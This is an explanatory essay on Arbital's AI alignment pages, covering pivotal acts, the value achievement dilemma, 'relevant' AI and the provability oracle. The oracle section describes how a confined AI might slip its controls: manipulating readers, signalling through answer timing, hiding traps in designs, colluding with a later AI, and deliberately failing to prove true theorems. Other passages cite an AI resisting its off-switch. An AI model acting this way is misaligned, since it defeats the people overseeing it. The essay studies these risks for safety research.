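# How the Arbital pages on AI alignment defined "pivotal acts", and what the term did to MIRI's strategy

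## What was Arbital, and who wrote its pages on AI strategy?

In research on making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, a pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference to the world a billion years later. The term comes from Arbital, a wiki-like website of explanations that ran from 2015 to 2017. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the page that introduced it, along with most of the site's other pages on AI. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose strategy later drew on the idea. The current version of Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for good outcomes, but before November 2021 "pivotal" also covered catastrophes.

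### The website, 2015 to 2017

Yudkowsky pitched the project to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, around the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to map out knowledge, found nearly all of them defunct, and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015, after failing to find a decent startup idea. Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev wrote all the code. Andreev's history of the project, *Arbital postmortem*, appeared in early 2018 and is the best single source for the site's chronology, though he calls the dates fuzzy. Yudkowsky and the two colleagues who joined later read it before Andreev published it.

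By the summer of 2015 the plan had five parts: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings for pages, and karma (a score for users). Explanations came first. The founders wanted something better than Wikipedia, with one concept per page and software that ordered the pages to suit what each reader already knew. They mainly meant to explain AI safety. But they thought a site only about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would not come into general use, so they later focused on mathematics.

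At the end of 2015, Arbital's team opened a private test version to MIRI. Andreev had hoped this would bring in users other than Yudkowsky, but MIRI's other staff took it up slowly, and only many months later. According to Andreev, Yudkowsky was still the only serious user in August 2016. On strategy, the AI pages are therefore closer to one researcher's working notes than to the encyclopedia entries they resemble. Nothing in Andreev's history suggests that MIRI as an institution reviewed or adopted them.

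Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the team turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. At the height of this period, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages a week, and between 50 and 200 people read the site each day. The company raised $300,000 in August. But too few people wanted to write. In December 2016, *Arbital as single conversational locus*, by team members alexei and Eric B, proposed the site as a new home for conversations that had scattered as the online forum LessWrong declined. Early in 2017 Andreev burned out, and after his return the team split over what to do next. Rogstad and Zolayvar left. In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Andreev announced that he would build a blogging platform instead. By the end of the year he had given that up and begun to close the company, with the software and intellectual property going to MIRI.

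### How the pages worked

An Arbital page had a title, a one-line description and, often, a longer summary that popped up when a reader hovered over a link to it. The one-line description was called "clickbait" in the software. For example, the clickbait for the page on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it, is "I can't let you do that, Dave." Links to unwritten pages showed in red.

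Pages also had parents and children, which arranged them from general to particular, and one page could appear in several places. Authors could mark what a reader had to know before starting a page and what the page would teach. They could also write a second version of a topic for a different audience, which Arbital called a "lens" and displayed as a tab. Readers could propose edits, and the site kept each page's history.

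Arbital introduced probability votes with claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Users voted by giving the proposition a probability or by marking how far they agreed. Andreev places this feature in the turn toward discussion after August 2016, and the hope was that bloggers would reuse each other's claims and so see where people disagreed. One of Yudkowsky's AI pages has the same form. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* concerns the probability that an AI strong enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimization, meaning a process that pushes a system hard toward getting results. A participant in a later online discussion gave Yudkowsky's own figure as 75%. Another replied that the statement was hard to interpret, and that on an intuitive reading it deserved more than 95%. We can learn rather little from votes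 on a proposition that readers understand differently.

### Yudkowsky, MIRI and "value alignment theory"

In 2015 Yudkowsky was MIRI's co-founder and a research fellow there. The institute was small, and people could disagree about its purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records an October 2013 discussion in which the funder Holden Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own "FAI" or about producing research that anyone could use. "FAI" was short for Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's older name for a machine with good goals. The Arbital pages on strategy, which followed within a couple of years, concern the more basic question of what a success, by MIRI or anyone else, would have to change.

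On Arbital, Yudkowsky called the subject "value alignment theory" (VAT). "Value" was a placeholder for whatever the speaker ultimately wants for the future of intelligent life, so that people with different moral views could use the same vocabulary. The broader name "AI alignment" later replaced it in many places, though the abbreviation VAT still appears in page titles and descriptions. The two names differ slightly in scope. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* defines the AI alignment problem as creating AIs such that running them leads to outcomes of acceptably high value. The value alignment problem is narrower and concerns AIs that themselves want such outcomes. One could in principle make progress on the first without the second, for instance by confining an AI or making sure that it accepts correction.

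### Superintelligence and existential catastrophe

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms every human at every cognitive problem. In *The Value Loading Problem*, a short essay for the website Edge, Yudkowsky (2015) argued that superintelligence deserved most of the attention because more powerful minds have bigger effects on the world, so that is where the value at stake lies. He added that he was not predicting superintelligence soon. The idea that machines might reach this level abruptly, in an "intelligence explosion", is older than MIRI. According to the MIRI paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, I. J. Good was the first to articulate it.

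The argument that a superintelligence could decide the long-run future has two steps. The first, which the Arbital page credits to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that life that began on Earth has only two stable states in the long run, extinction and superintelligence. If intelligent life dies out, it seems unlikely to arise here again. If it becomes superintelligent, it will presumably spread through the universe and stay superintelligent for as long as physics allows. The second step is that a sufficiently advanced agent is very likely to keep its goals, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows that more people would then die. Together, the steps imply that the first superintelligence's goals could remain in force more or less forever,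 whether they are humane or as pointless as making as many paperclips as possible.

Much of the argument depends on its first step, which Yudkowsky does little to defend. He writes that civilization is "bound to wander into" one of the two states eventually, but doesn't say why it could not remain near its present level for a very long time, perhaps by deliberate choice. The text also still contains a note to find the citation for his own earlier statement of the idea.

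An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the potential value of the future. The *Pivotal act* page defines it as the opposite of a pivotal act, an event that will make a large negative difference a billion years later. Extinction is the plainest case, but an older summary of the dilemma page, which survives on LessWrong, also counts "the corruption of the cosmic endowment", meaning all the matter and energy in the stars that probes from Earth could reach. An AI that turned those stars into paperclips would bring about an existential catastrophe even if some humans survived. A war that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild would probably not count, because it might make little difference in a billion years. Yudkowsky's examples include a careless project that builds a misaligned AI, engineered viruses that wreck civilization so badly that the survivors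 die out, and war between powers armed with nanotechnology.

### Where the strategy pages sat

The top page of the subject, Arbital's *AI alignment*, listed well over a hundred pages beneath it. Most concern technical difficulties, such as how to build a machine that allows people to switch it off. The pages on strategy are a small group among them, and this is the part of the tree that holds them:

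- AI alignment
  - Relevant powerful agent
  - Relevant limited AI
  - Value achievement dilemma
    - Moral hazards in AGI development
    - Coordinative AI development hypothetical
    - Pivotal act
    - Cosmic endowment
    - Aligning an AGI adds significant development time

"AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn and act across many domains. An index in an older scrape of Arbital lists Yudkowsky as the author of "Value achievement dilemma", both "relevant" pages and the page on pivotal events. Other people also wrote for the AI section, including Nate Soares of MIRI, who is listed as the author of the page on corrigibility. The index gives only one name per page, but other people may have written parts of these pages because the site was open to edits.

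Yudkowsky thus placed his definition of "pivotal" events under the value achievement dilemma, the dilemma about humanity's future. His definition of "relevant" AIs is in *Relevant powerful agent*, whose only parent page is "AI alignment". The two definitions still share an idea, because an AI is relevant if it is powerful enough to change humanity's overall situation, which the dilemma page describes. The page hierarchy is not a reliable guide to how the ideas are ordered. The text of the dilemma page treats AI alignment as a subproblem of the dilemma, since other routes to a good future might exist, for example through people with enhanced intelligence, but the hierarchy puts the dilemma under AI alignment.

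### What survives of the text

People now quote these pages from copies, because by the mid-2020s the original site no longer let anyone log in or register, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved the public pages to LessWrong. The team estimated in its announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, that Yudkowsky had written roughly a quarter of a million words, mostly on subjects related to alignment. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong, has hosted a mirror of Arbital for much longer. Commenters on the announcement praised the mirror's speed but noted that it lacks many of the original features, including the probability votes and the means of choosing between lenses.

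Neither copy shows the site as it stood in 2015. The GreaterWrong mirror has the 2021 wording of "Pivotal act" and marks "pivotal event" as a deprecated term. The older scrape lists the page as "Pivotal event", with the same one-line description that the mirror gives for "Pivotal act". The mirror's dilemma page still refers readers to "the page on pivotal events".

Editing continues on LessWrong. Its version of *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, by Yudkowsky and Bagiński, last changed on 5 November 2025 and replaces the run-together page names of the old wiki text with ordinary phrases. That edit was cosmetic, but readers can't know this without comparing copies. LessWrong's editors also changed the original arrangement of the pages by removing some duplicates and adding articles on decision theory.

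LessWrong's revision pages show some of the older wording. They place deleted and inserted words next to each other, so a plain copy of the dilemma page's history contains the string "valueAI alignment", where an editor replaced "value" with "AI". The claim that a sufficiently advanced agent "will be stable" in its motivations became "very likely to be stable", and "problems" in the early summary became "potential existential catastrophes". Older revisions also contain a passage about a restricted AI, a "genie" forbidden to model other minds, that the current article lacks. The revision pages show only fragments of the older text, so a sentence that does not appear among the changes may have been there all along.

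An online comment from November 2021 also quotes part of the opening of the page on pivotal events as it stood before the rewrite. The excerpt includes the old definition, which covered losses as well as wins, but not the full page.

Andreev's (2015) *Arbital* page describing the site was created on 30 March 2015 and last updated on 8 August 2016. It presents Arbital as a place for "intuitive math explanations", an aim the team adopted only in 2016, so that wording must come from the later revision. The 2015 date for the page on pivotal events comes from a retrospective post, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. That date fits Andreev's chronology, in which Yudkowsky was the site's main user in 2015 and the team turned to mathematics the following spring, but the chronology doesn't narrow it to a month.

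## What did the Arbital pages count as a win for humanity?

Yudkowsky's fullest account of a good outcome is on Arbital's page about the value achievement dilemma. He defined the dilemma as the question of how intelligent life from Earth achieves an acceptable proportion of its potential value, and a win is a future in which it does. Because the question doesn't mention AI, he could judge any plan, from building an aligned AI to raising human intelligence, by whether its success would make such a future achievable.

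### How much value a win requires

The page contains three standards. In the question itself, the standard is "an acceptable proportion" of the potential value. In the one-line description, which LessWrong's revision page preserves, it is "most" of that value. In a passage on alternatives to AI alignment, Yudkowsky describes alignment work as an attempt to open a path to "almost all of the achievable value". A civilization that settled a handful of nearby stars and lived well there might count as acceptable, but it would fall far short of almost all. Yudkowsky doesn't choose between the standards. He also leaves what counts as "value" to a separate question, the value selection problem, so people who agree that extinction is a loss could still disagree about whether a particular future is a win.

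The amount humanity could lose helps to explain why even a pleasant future on Earth might count as a failure. *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, puts the cosmic endowment at 10^85 computational operations or more, enough to run about 10^58 human lives as brain simulations. In a footnote to MIRI's *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, Soares wrote that if humanity never built AGI and never used the cosmic endowment, the tragedy would be comparable "on an astronomical scale" to AGI wiping us out. On this view, avoiding dangerous AI forever would not be enough to count as a win.

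### Ways to win and ways to lose

Yudkowsky calls extinction and superintelligence "attractors", a term from dynamical systems for states that a system tends to move into and then stay in. If a superintelligence keeps its goals, whether the future is a win depends on the goals it starts with. In the good case, it might be "fun-loving" or act on the reflective equilibrium of its makers' civilization, meaning the values people would settle on after thinking them through. Yudkowsky puts all the AIs with pointless goals into one "equivalence class", presumably because the future has the same value whichever worthless thing they produce.

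Yudkowsky thinks that a misaligned AI is much less likely to come from malicious builders than from careless ones. Against this and the other dangers on his list, he names three events that could lead to a good outcome:

- Someone creates an autonomous AGI with fully correct values.
- Someone creates a Task AGI, an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users, and it is powerful enough to stop others from creating a hostile AI.
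- People with enhanced intelligence appear who can solve the alignment problem and want to. One of his examples is a cluster of 64 people whose brains exchange information through computer interfaces.

Only the autonomous AGI would produce a win directly. A Task AGI would remove a threat and leave the rest of the dilemma for later, and Yudkowsky calls it a "band-aid". The enhanced humans would still have to do the alignment research, and they could be dangerous themselves. Yudkowsky describes the problem as making smarter humans "preferably without driving them insane or otherwise ending up with evil ones", and an older summary of the page lists "insane smart uploads" among the potential existential catastrophes. Uploads are copies of human minds that run on computers. He doesn't estimate whether enhancement is more likely to lead to a win or a catastrophe.

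### The double test

Yudkowsky proposed a "double test" for these routes and any other alternative to AI alignment. The alternative must be easier or safer than the easiest pivotal form of the alignment problem, and it must change the overall situation enough to open "a clear path to victory".

He used "pivotal" for whatever settles the long-run outcome or drastically changes its odds, and this makes the comparison harder for the alternatives. They have to be compared with the least demanding kind of aligned AI that would still transform the situation, such as a Task AGI, rather than with a perfectly aligned autonomous AGI. For example, it would not be enough to show that raising human intelligence is easier than giving an AI the whole of human values. Someone would also have to show that it is easier or safer than building a limited AI that can stop rival projects.

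The demand for a clear path excludes proposals that are safe but would change little. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that can only prove theorems. Another is the "Genie" of the deleted passage, an AI that carries out orders but isn't allowed to model other minds. Such an AI could invent nanotechnology, and the obvious plan would be to use it to shut down all other AI projects gently, for instance by copying their software and sealing their hardware. But an AI that can't model agents may be unable to identify AI projects. It could still heal the sick and feed the hungry. Yudkowsky grants that this is "a conventional good" but sees no path to victory in it, because other projects would go on building AI.

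This is a demanding standard for success, since ending hunger and disease would be among the greatest achievements in history. But Yudkowsky applies it only to things that people propose *instead of* solving alignment, and a cure for disease could fail the test and still be well worth having.

### How the wording changed

LessWrong's revision page gives no dates, but the edits show which wording came first. An early summary described the challenge as "configuring our endowment into a state of high value". It said a value-aligned agent would solve the dilemma and enhanced humans might too, but it gave no test for whether a strategy was relevant. A later summary replaced "configuring" with "steering" and added a test, under which a strategy is relevant "only if success is a game-changer for the overall dilemma humanity faces". In this version, aligned AIs and enhanced humans both "seem to qualify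 as strategically relevant", and the theorem prover does not.

The main text's opening paragraph also changed. In an older version, alternatives to AI had to "resolve our basic dilemmas" as a powerful and well-aligned AI could. The current version adds a weaker option, "or at least change the nature of the gameboard", and gives the example of a Task AGI that prevents destruction by later AGI projects. The "gameboard" phrase did not directly replace "strategically relevant", which is in the summary.

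The added sentence still affects what Yudkowsky required of a plan. A Task AGI, he writes there, "cannot solve the whole problem", so it would have failed the older requirement, taken literally. Under the newer one, a plan can succeed without delivering a win, as long as it leaves humanity in a much better position to get one.

### The phrase "existential win"

Yudkowsky does not use the phrase "existential win" on the dilemma page, where he writes of "victory", and it does not appear in the page's revision history. His old definition of a pivotal event has only "win or loss". The longer phrase turns up in 2022 in comments by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. That April he wrote, with the approval of Yudkowsky and Soares, that they had come to think "existential wins" were more likely if the wider community had more candid conversations. He repeated this in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions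 of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). He used the phrase in passing, as the opposite of doom. It looks like later MIRI shorthand, and there is little reason to treat it as one of Arbital's technical terms.

Philosophers had meanwhile proposed a more exact counterpart to existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, defined catastrophe in terms of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. They called the chance of something extremely good happening "existential hope". Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, credits them with the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. On an expected-value definition, an event can qualify by making a good future much more probable, even if it does not guarantee that future. Using a Task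 AGI to end the threat from other projects could therefore be a eucatastrophe without being a win. The post announcing Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, which has the same title, includes the remark that MIRI would be seeking to increase existential hope if it was aiming to build a safe AI.

### The debt to Bostrom

Yudkowsky's unfinished citations for the claim about two stable states point to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and, for his own earlier version, to "CFAI? PtS?". These abbreviations probably refer to *Creating Friendly AI* and *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote around 2000. If either contains the claim, he made it well before Bostrom's book, and it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

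Yudkowsky's debt to Bostrom on existential risk is easier to see. Bostrom's 2002 essay defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and Bostrom (2009) used nearly the same words for an existential disaster. Yudkowsky's dilemma also concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" and measures outcomes against its potential, but he asks what would secure the gains. Both men expect history to end in one of a few lasting states. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom says that humanity's very long-term future "may be relatively easy to predict".

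An objection to Bostrom also applies to Yudkowsky. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's definition for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because worldwide disasters that cause mass suffering don't count if humanity recovers. Yudkowsky's test treats worldwide benefits the same way. One could reply that both men are only singling out the events that fix what is possible for everyone who comes later, not ranking everything that matters morally. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that some outcomes are permanent.

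### Are there only two stable states?

Bostrom's definition suggests a third possibility, in which a civilization survives with its potential permanently curtailed, without necessarily being superintelligent. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that such a civilization could not stay that way.

Bostrom's work offers some support for this answer. He argues that humans are still evolving and that evolution favors groups with many children. If our social and economic conditions were "magically frozen", population would eventually outgrow resources, as Malthus predicted. The present state would not maintain itself, but a crowded and poor world might last a very long time without reaching either of Yudkowsky's end states. *Superintelligence* also contains an argument for an upward pull. A patient, united civilization that is careful about existential risks and has no opponents could take over much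 of the accessible universe, and Bostrom thinks our own intelligence would be enough for this. But humanity is neither united nor especially patient, and the argument doesn't show that we will do what such a civilization could.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) treats permanence more carefully. Its main claim is that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Digital error correction could preserve a description of the values without loss. An institution could guard against gradual changes in the AIs that act on those values by restarting an unchanged copy to judge hard cases, or by asking many AIs and following the majority.

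This supports Yudkowsky's view that goals could last, but it offers less support for his claim about the number of end states. The values could include democratic decision-making, reverence for a particular religion, or a ban on certain weapons. An institution could preserve such values with roughly human-level AI, without superintelligence. It could even stop technological progress to protect them, though it might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. That would be a long-lived third state that fits neither of Yudkowsky's descriptions. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that this is feasible and doesn't estimate how likely any of it is.

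A single AI might or might not keep its goals without such precautions. MIRI's 2018 update lists the Gandhi argument among the institute's contributions, as a reason to think that an aligned AI is possible. If an AI with good goals wants to keep them, they might last. A participant in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, an online discussion from 2022, objected that the argument only works for an agent that already has a fixed goal and doesn't explain why an AI would develop one. Another participant replied that, as Yudkowsky sees it, goals probably start out unstable and become more stable over time, because agents with stable goals are better at steering the future. If so, an AI would keep the goals it has when they stabilize, and these may differ from the ones its makers gave it. The future could still become permanent, but the makers would have less control over what it was.

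### Must a plan show a complete path to victory?

Yudkowsky's demand for a clear path stops people from making an AI safer by removing everything that would have made it useful, and then counting the result as progress on the whole problem. He still reasoned this way in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. If all powerful actors refrained from building AGI, he wrote, that "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it", because weaker and weaker actors would become able to build it.

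A delay can still be valuable. Suppose that alignment research has a 2% chance of securing a win, and that closer monitoring of AI projects would buy enough time to raise this to 5%. The monitoring would not secure a win by itself, but it would add three percentage points, more than the research alone provides. Requiring every measure to open a clear path to victory would rule it out. The AI researcher Andrew Critch similarly argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many institutions could bring about a pivotal outcome together, without any one of them performing a pivotal act.

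The test makes more sense for whole plans. By 2024, MIRI aimed to persuade governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. On Yudkowsky's earlier reasoning, a shutdown would only be a delay. The online discussion of MIRI's strategy update from that year gives a longer plan as the "leading answer". Humanity would stop building powerful AGI for long enough to develop enhanced human intelligence, uploading or something similar. The shutdown alone doesn't open a clear path to victory, but the longer plan might, because it leads to the enhanced humans on Yudkowsky's original list.

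## When did an AI count as "relevant"?

Yudkowsky applied his double test to plans and used the word "relevant" for individual machines. On Arbital, an agent counts as relevant when it has enough cognitive power to be "a game-changer" for the value achievement dilemma. It is irrelevant if it is too weak to make much difference, or if the problems it can solve and the tasks its makers authorize would leave the overall situation much the same. So even a superintelligence could be irrelevant if its makers let it do only trivial things.

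Yudkowsky tied the definition to a flowchart of possible outcomes. An AI with good values is relevant to the extent that people can use it to produce a benefit that solves the larger dilemma, or that it is part of a larger plan that does so without any "Then a miracle occurs" steps. His example of a relevant agent can design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, use them to develop nanotechnology, and shut down other AI projects. Its programmers must also have good reason to think this is safe enough to authorize. An agent that is allowed only to prove or disprove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is not relevant unless the answer somehow completely changes the dilemma.

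### Good outcomes and bad ones

The definition was at first mostly about usefulness. In an earlier version on LessWrong's revision page, which doesn't date the changes, an agent was irrelevant only because of the problems it could solve or the tasks it could perform. A later edit added that an agent might be too weak. Another changed "an AI" in the flowchart sentence to "a value-aligned AI" and added that a powerful agent is relevant at all if it can bring about "good or bad outcomes". The example of something that can't was a big neural net, which "doesn't end the world one way or another", presumably referring to the networks of the mid-2010s.

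Next to these changes, Yudkowsky remarked in brackets that "a better word than 'relevant' might be helpful here." His dissatisfaction isn't surprising, since the word now covered both an AI that rescues humanity and one that destroys it.

### The provability oracle

The most developed example of an irrelevant AI is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky arrives at its design through a dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice thinks an oracle is obviously safer than an AI that acts in the world. Bob, who speaks as a MIRI researcher, doubts this. He says an oracle's safety depends on how well its makers can give it the stable goal of doing nothing except answering questions, and that this goal is hard to formalize.

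Alice responds by sealing the machine in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, inside three layers of simulation, and telling it nothing about its hardware. From here on the text is rough notes labeled "Work in progress", but the argument is clear enough. Bob objects that the AI could manipulate whoever reads its answers, and that it could deduce a lot from its own code even if nobody told it about humans. Alice limits the answers to a few bits. Bob points out that the timing of an answer can also carry information, so she fixes the timing.

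She then proposes asking the AI which of two policies would better get the world out of its trouble with AI. Bob says nobody could trust the reply. An AI with the wrong goals could choose the answer that led to a hostile AI later on, and the two AIs might cooperate without ever communicating. Even one bit of advice can do harm if people act on it and can't check it.

Alice's last design solves this by removing the advice. People choose a theorem in advance. The AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation for most of mathematics, and passes its proof to a simple program that checks each step. This verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and no human sees anything the AI wrote. *Relevant limited AI* describes a similar design, in which the proofs are in higher-order logic, a formal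 language for computer-checked mathematics. The verifier's exact code is unknown to the AI, and the machine sits in a shielded box.

Such an AI might be "cognitively containable", meaning it has no kinds of options that people have failed to think of. It can submit a valid proof, which the verifier scores as 1, or fail to, which scores 0. Yudkowsky explains in *Safe but useless*, last edited in June 2016, that a hostile superintelligence could deliberately fail to prove a true theorem, so a 0 would mean little. But it could not get a 1 for an unprovable theorem without breaking the verifier, so people could very likely trust a 1 even if they didn't trust the AI.

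Bob agrees that the complete system might work, but says it is "now useless". Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann Hypothesis, or using it to advance mathematics beyond what humans could do in two hundred years. Bob compares this to adding one more thing to a big pool. He says the oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's own field only a week or a month ahead, because most of MIRI's work is thinking up theorems. Its researchers had almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted and still been unsure after a week whether it was provable. Alice proposes that the oracle suggest theorems as well. Bob worries that this would restore the rich output channel she had just removed, and that a hostile AI could hide a trap in the outline of a new AI design.

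The estimate of a week or a month comes from a fictional character, is not based on data, and concerns the research MIRI was doing at the time. Such a machine might be more useful to other research programs.

A reader's comment on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* suggests a way to get more than a single yes or no from the oracle. The reader compares it to a good SAT solver, a program that finds out whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Someone can recover the assignment through yes-or-no questions by asking whether a solution starts with 1, then asking about the second digit, and so on. A thousand-digit solution would take roughly a thousand questions. If the solution encodes a design, people get the design, and the oracle is more useful than Bob allows. It is also less safe, because the AI could steer people toward the solution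 it preferred by refusing to confirm others. The reader grants that an AI that sometimes declines to answer could cause trouble.

A later online post, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, also suggests twenty uses, including encryption that no future AI could break and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". But the imagined oracle is much stronger than Alice's, because it translates loosely stated problems into formal ones by itself and writes a readable summary of each proof. Commenters objected that nobody knows how to state most of the twenty problems formally, and that doing so would be the hard part. The author estimated that only two or three were practical with systems built before the singularity, and said the list was meant to refute the claim that mathematical provers would not help at all. The exchange mostly supports Bob's point that finding the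 right theorem is harder than proving it.

Yudkowsky rejects the proposal that humanity simply agree to build only provability oracles. He argues that humanity can't coordinate well enough to develop only one kind of AI indefinitely, and that the oracle has no obvious use that would stop anyone from building another kind. The proposal would therefore make one machine safe without resolving the dilemma. His argument assumes that a lasting worldwide agreement is out of reach, which is a judgment about politics. If governments could enforce such an agreement, it would stop people from building other kinds of AI, and the oracle would add little.

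### Safety against usefulness

The oracle is an extreme case of a trade-off that Yudkowsky saw in many AI safety proposals. These proposals restrict the AI so severely that it can no longer do anything that might solve the larger dilemma. Proposals to use AI for something with enough impact run into all the usual safety problems, especially if the AI must act in the real world, which tends to require "full trust" in it.

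In *Safe but useless*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to making a pair of scissors safe. Scissors that can cut paper can do some damage, while scissors with their blades in foam rubber are safe but can cut only clay, which nobody has found very useful. He adds that a rock would be the ideal model of a perfectly safe and useless agent.

In the dialogue, Bob weighs safety against usefulness by comparing the oracle with a genie that can act in the world. He argues that if the oracle were only 0.01% safer, or 99.9% as difficult to build, the gain wouldn't justify the lost usefulness. The chance of a win is the chance that the builders make the AI safe, multiplied by the chance that a safe version leads to a win. To take invented numbers, if a genie has a 10% chance of being safe and a safe genie would almost certainly lead to a win, the chance of a win is about 10%. An oracle with a 90% chance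 of being safe would be a worse choice if a safe oracle led to a win only 5% of the time, because its chance of a win would be 4.5%. Alice's final design has an excellent chance of being safe but almost no chance of leading to a win.

This calculation leaves out what happens when the builders fail. Alice says that a question-answering AI is "a lot less dangerous assuming it fails", which matters a great deal if people can learn from the failure and try again. A failed genie might leave nobody alive to try again. Bob would presumably answer that other projects won't wait for the second attempt. The value of a safe failure therefore depends on how much time there is, which the dialogue doesn't settle.

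Yudkowsky concludes that people should say exactly how they intend to use a restricted AI to save the world, because the details will often show that the proposal is unsafe or useless. This seems right, and the advice is useful even to someone who expects a good compromise to exist. But the dialogue only shows that one sequence of restrictions made the AI useless. Alice went from an oracle that could advise on policy to one that could confirm theorems, and there may be many designs between the two.

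### An open problem

Yudkowsky treated the existence of a good compromise as an open problem. He wanted someone to propose a limited AI that would be much easier to make safe than AI in general and still useful enough to prevent catastrophe. In *Relevant limited AI* he asks for a task that would make great progress on the dilemma if the AI carried it out correctly. The AI would also have to meet at least one of three conditions:

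1. The outcome that people want is exceptionally easy to specify exactly, so that the AI is less likely to satisfy the specification in some extreme or unforeseen way. This counts only if researchers otherwise have a trustworthy way to build a low-impact AI, one that avoids large side effects.
2. An AI that runs known algorithms and doesn't improve itself could do the task, which would avoid the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. This too counts only if there is otherwise a trustworthy way to build such an AI.
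3. The AI's options are so few that people can contain it, but they include a trustworthy solution, which people could not otherwise find, to a challenge that resolves the dilemma.

The first two conditions don't remove the difficulty, since each depends on a solution to another problem in AI safety. The provability oracle meets half of the third condition, since it has few options, but nobody has found a world-saving solution among them. The section on additional difficulties in Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* contains only a note to fill it in later with "all the things that go wrong" when someone says that we just need AI that does some particular thing.

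A reader thought the standard was too low. The reader wrote that a safe AI could be useful even if it cost ten times as much to run as an unsafe one that did the same things, but that it would not resolve the dilemma. People would keep deploying the cheaper, unsafe AI unless they coordinated very well. The reader wanted safe systems that can acquire resources, produce things and influence politics nearly as effectively as any unsafe system that uses the same technology.

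The disagreement depends on how fast AI develops. If one project's AI becomes far stronger than all others within days, it could act before any competitor mattered, so its high cost might not be a problem. If many projects improve gradually side by side, an AI at ten times the cost would fall further behind every year. The reader noted that people in AI safety often assume a fast takeoff because it seems more cautious, but that it may be the less cautious assumption here. A reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, agreed that the definition of "relevant & limited" was "sensitive to beliefs about fast vs. slow takeoff" and said that he would have to flag this. The surviving copies contain no such warning and mention the issue only in the comments.

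### "Advanced" agents

Yudkowsky had a related term, sufficiently advanced AI. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses it for AIs potent enough that the safety methods for advanced agents become relevant and that they "can be decisive in the big-picture scale of events". The term is deliberately informal. Examples of what might make an AI advanced include learning domains that its makers didn't build in, understanding people well enough to manipulate them, and devising strategies that nobody foresaw.

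For example, an AI would have reason to resist being switched off if it knew that it was a computer with an off-switch, knew that being off would frustrate its goals, and could reason from goals to actions across many domains. Those abilities are therefore "advanced agent properties", and an AI with them might need the kind of corrigibility research that MIRI was doing. The AIs of the time were more like bees, which can build hives, or beavers, which can build dams, but neither of which can study the other's work and make a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure.

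*Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a short definition written a little later, made the threshold depend on the topic. An AI is sufficiently advanced when it is smart enough that people need to start thinking about whichever difficulty they are discussing, so it could be advanced for one purpose but not another. The term was once "something of a placeholder", according to the text on LessWrong's revision page, and the heading on the Arbital page still describes it as one.

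The definition was kept loose for a practical reason. Yudkowsky imagines a philosophy student who has "proved" that a machine can never be truly intelligent, and replies that if the machine is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's energy, it doesn't matter whether anyone calls it intelligent. The comments show the drawback of this looseness. One reader asked whether an agent had to meet both parts of the definition or only one. Another complained that the author, presumably Yudkowsky, moved between extremely powerful agents and agents better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, although most of the hard safety problems he discussed concerned the second kind.

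"Advanced" and "relevant" overlap, but an AI can be advanced without being relevant. A superintelligence that may only submit proofs to Alice's verifier is as advanced as an AI can be and needs all the safety work that implies, but it is irrelevant because nobody can use it to change anything.

### Would a relevant AI be highly optimized?

Yudkowsky also used "relevant" in a claim about what such machines would be like inside. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, which Yudkowsky and Bagiński edited, had its main text by December 2015. It gives two arguments, either of which would be enough: the practical ways of producing a powerful agent involve strong, general optimization, and a powerful agent would optimize itself.

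The counterexample is an AI that people make by applying large amounts of computing power to known algorithms and somehow prevent from modifying itself or creating other agents. Such an AI is possible only if both arguments fail. Yudkowsky thought the second would be harder to defeat, since keeping the AI from improving itself would take corrigibility or direct limits on its abilities.

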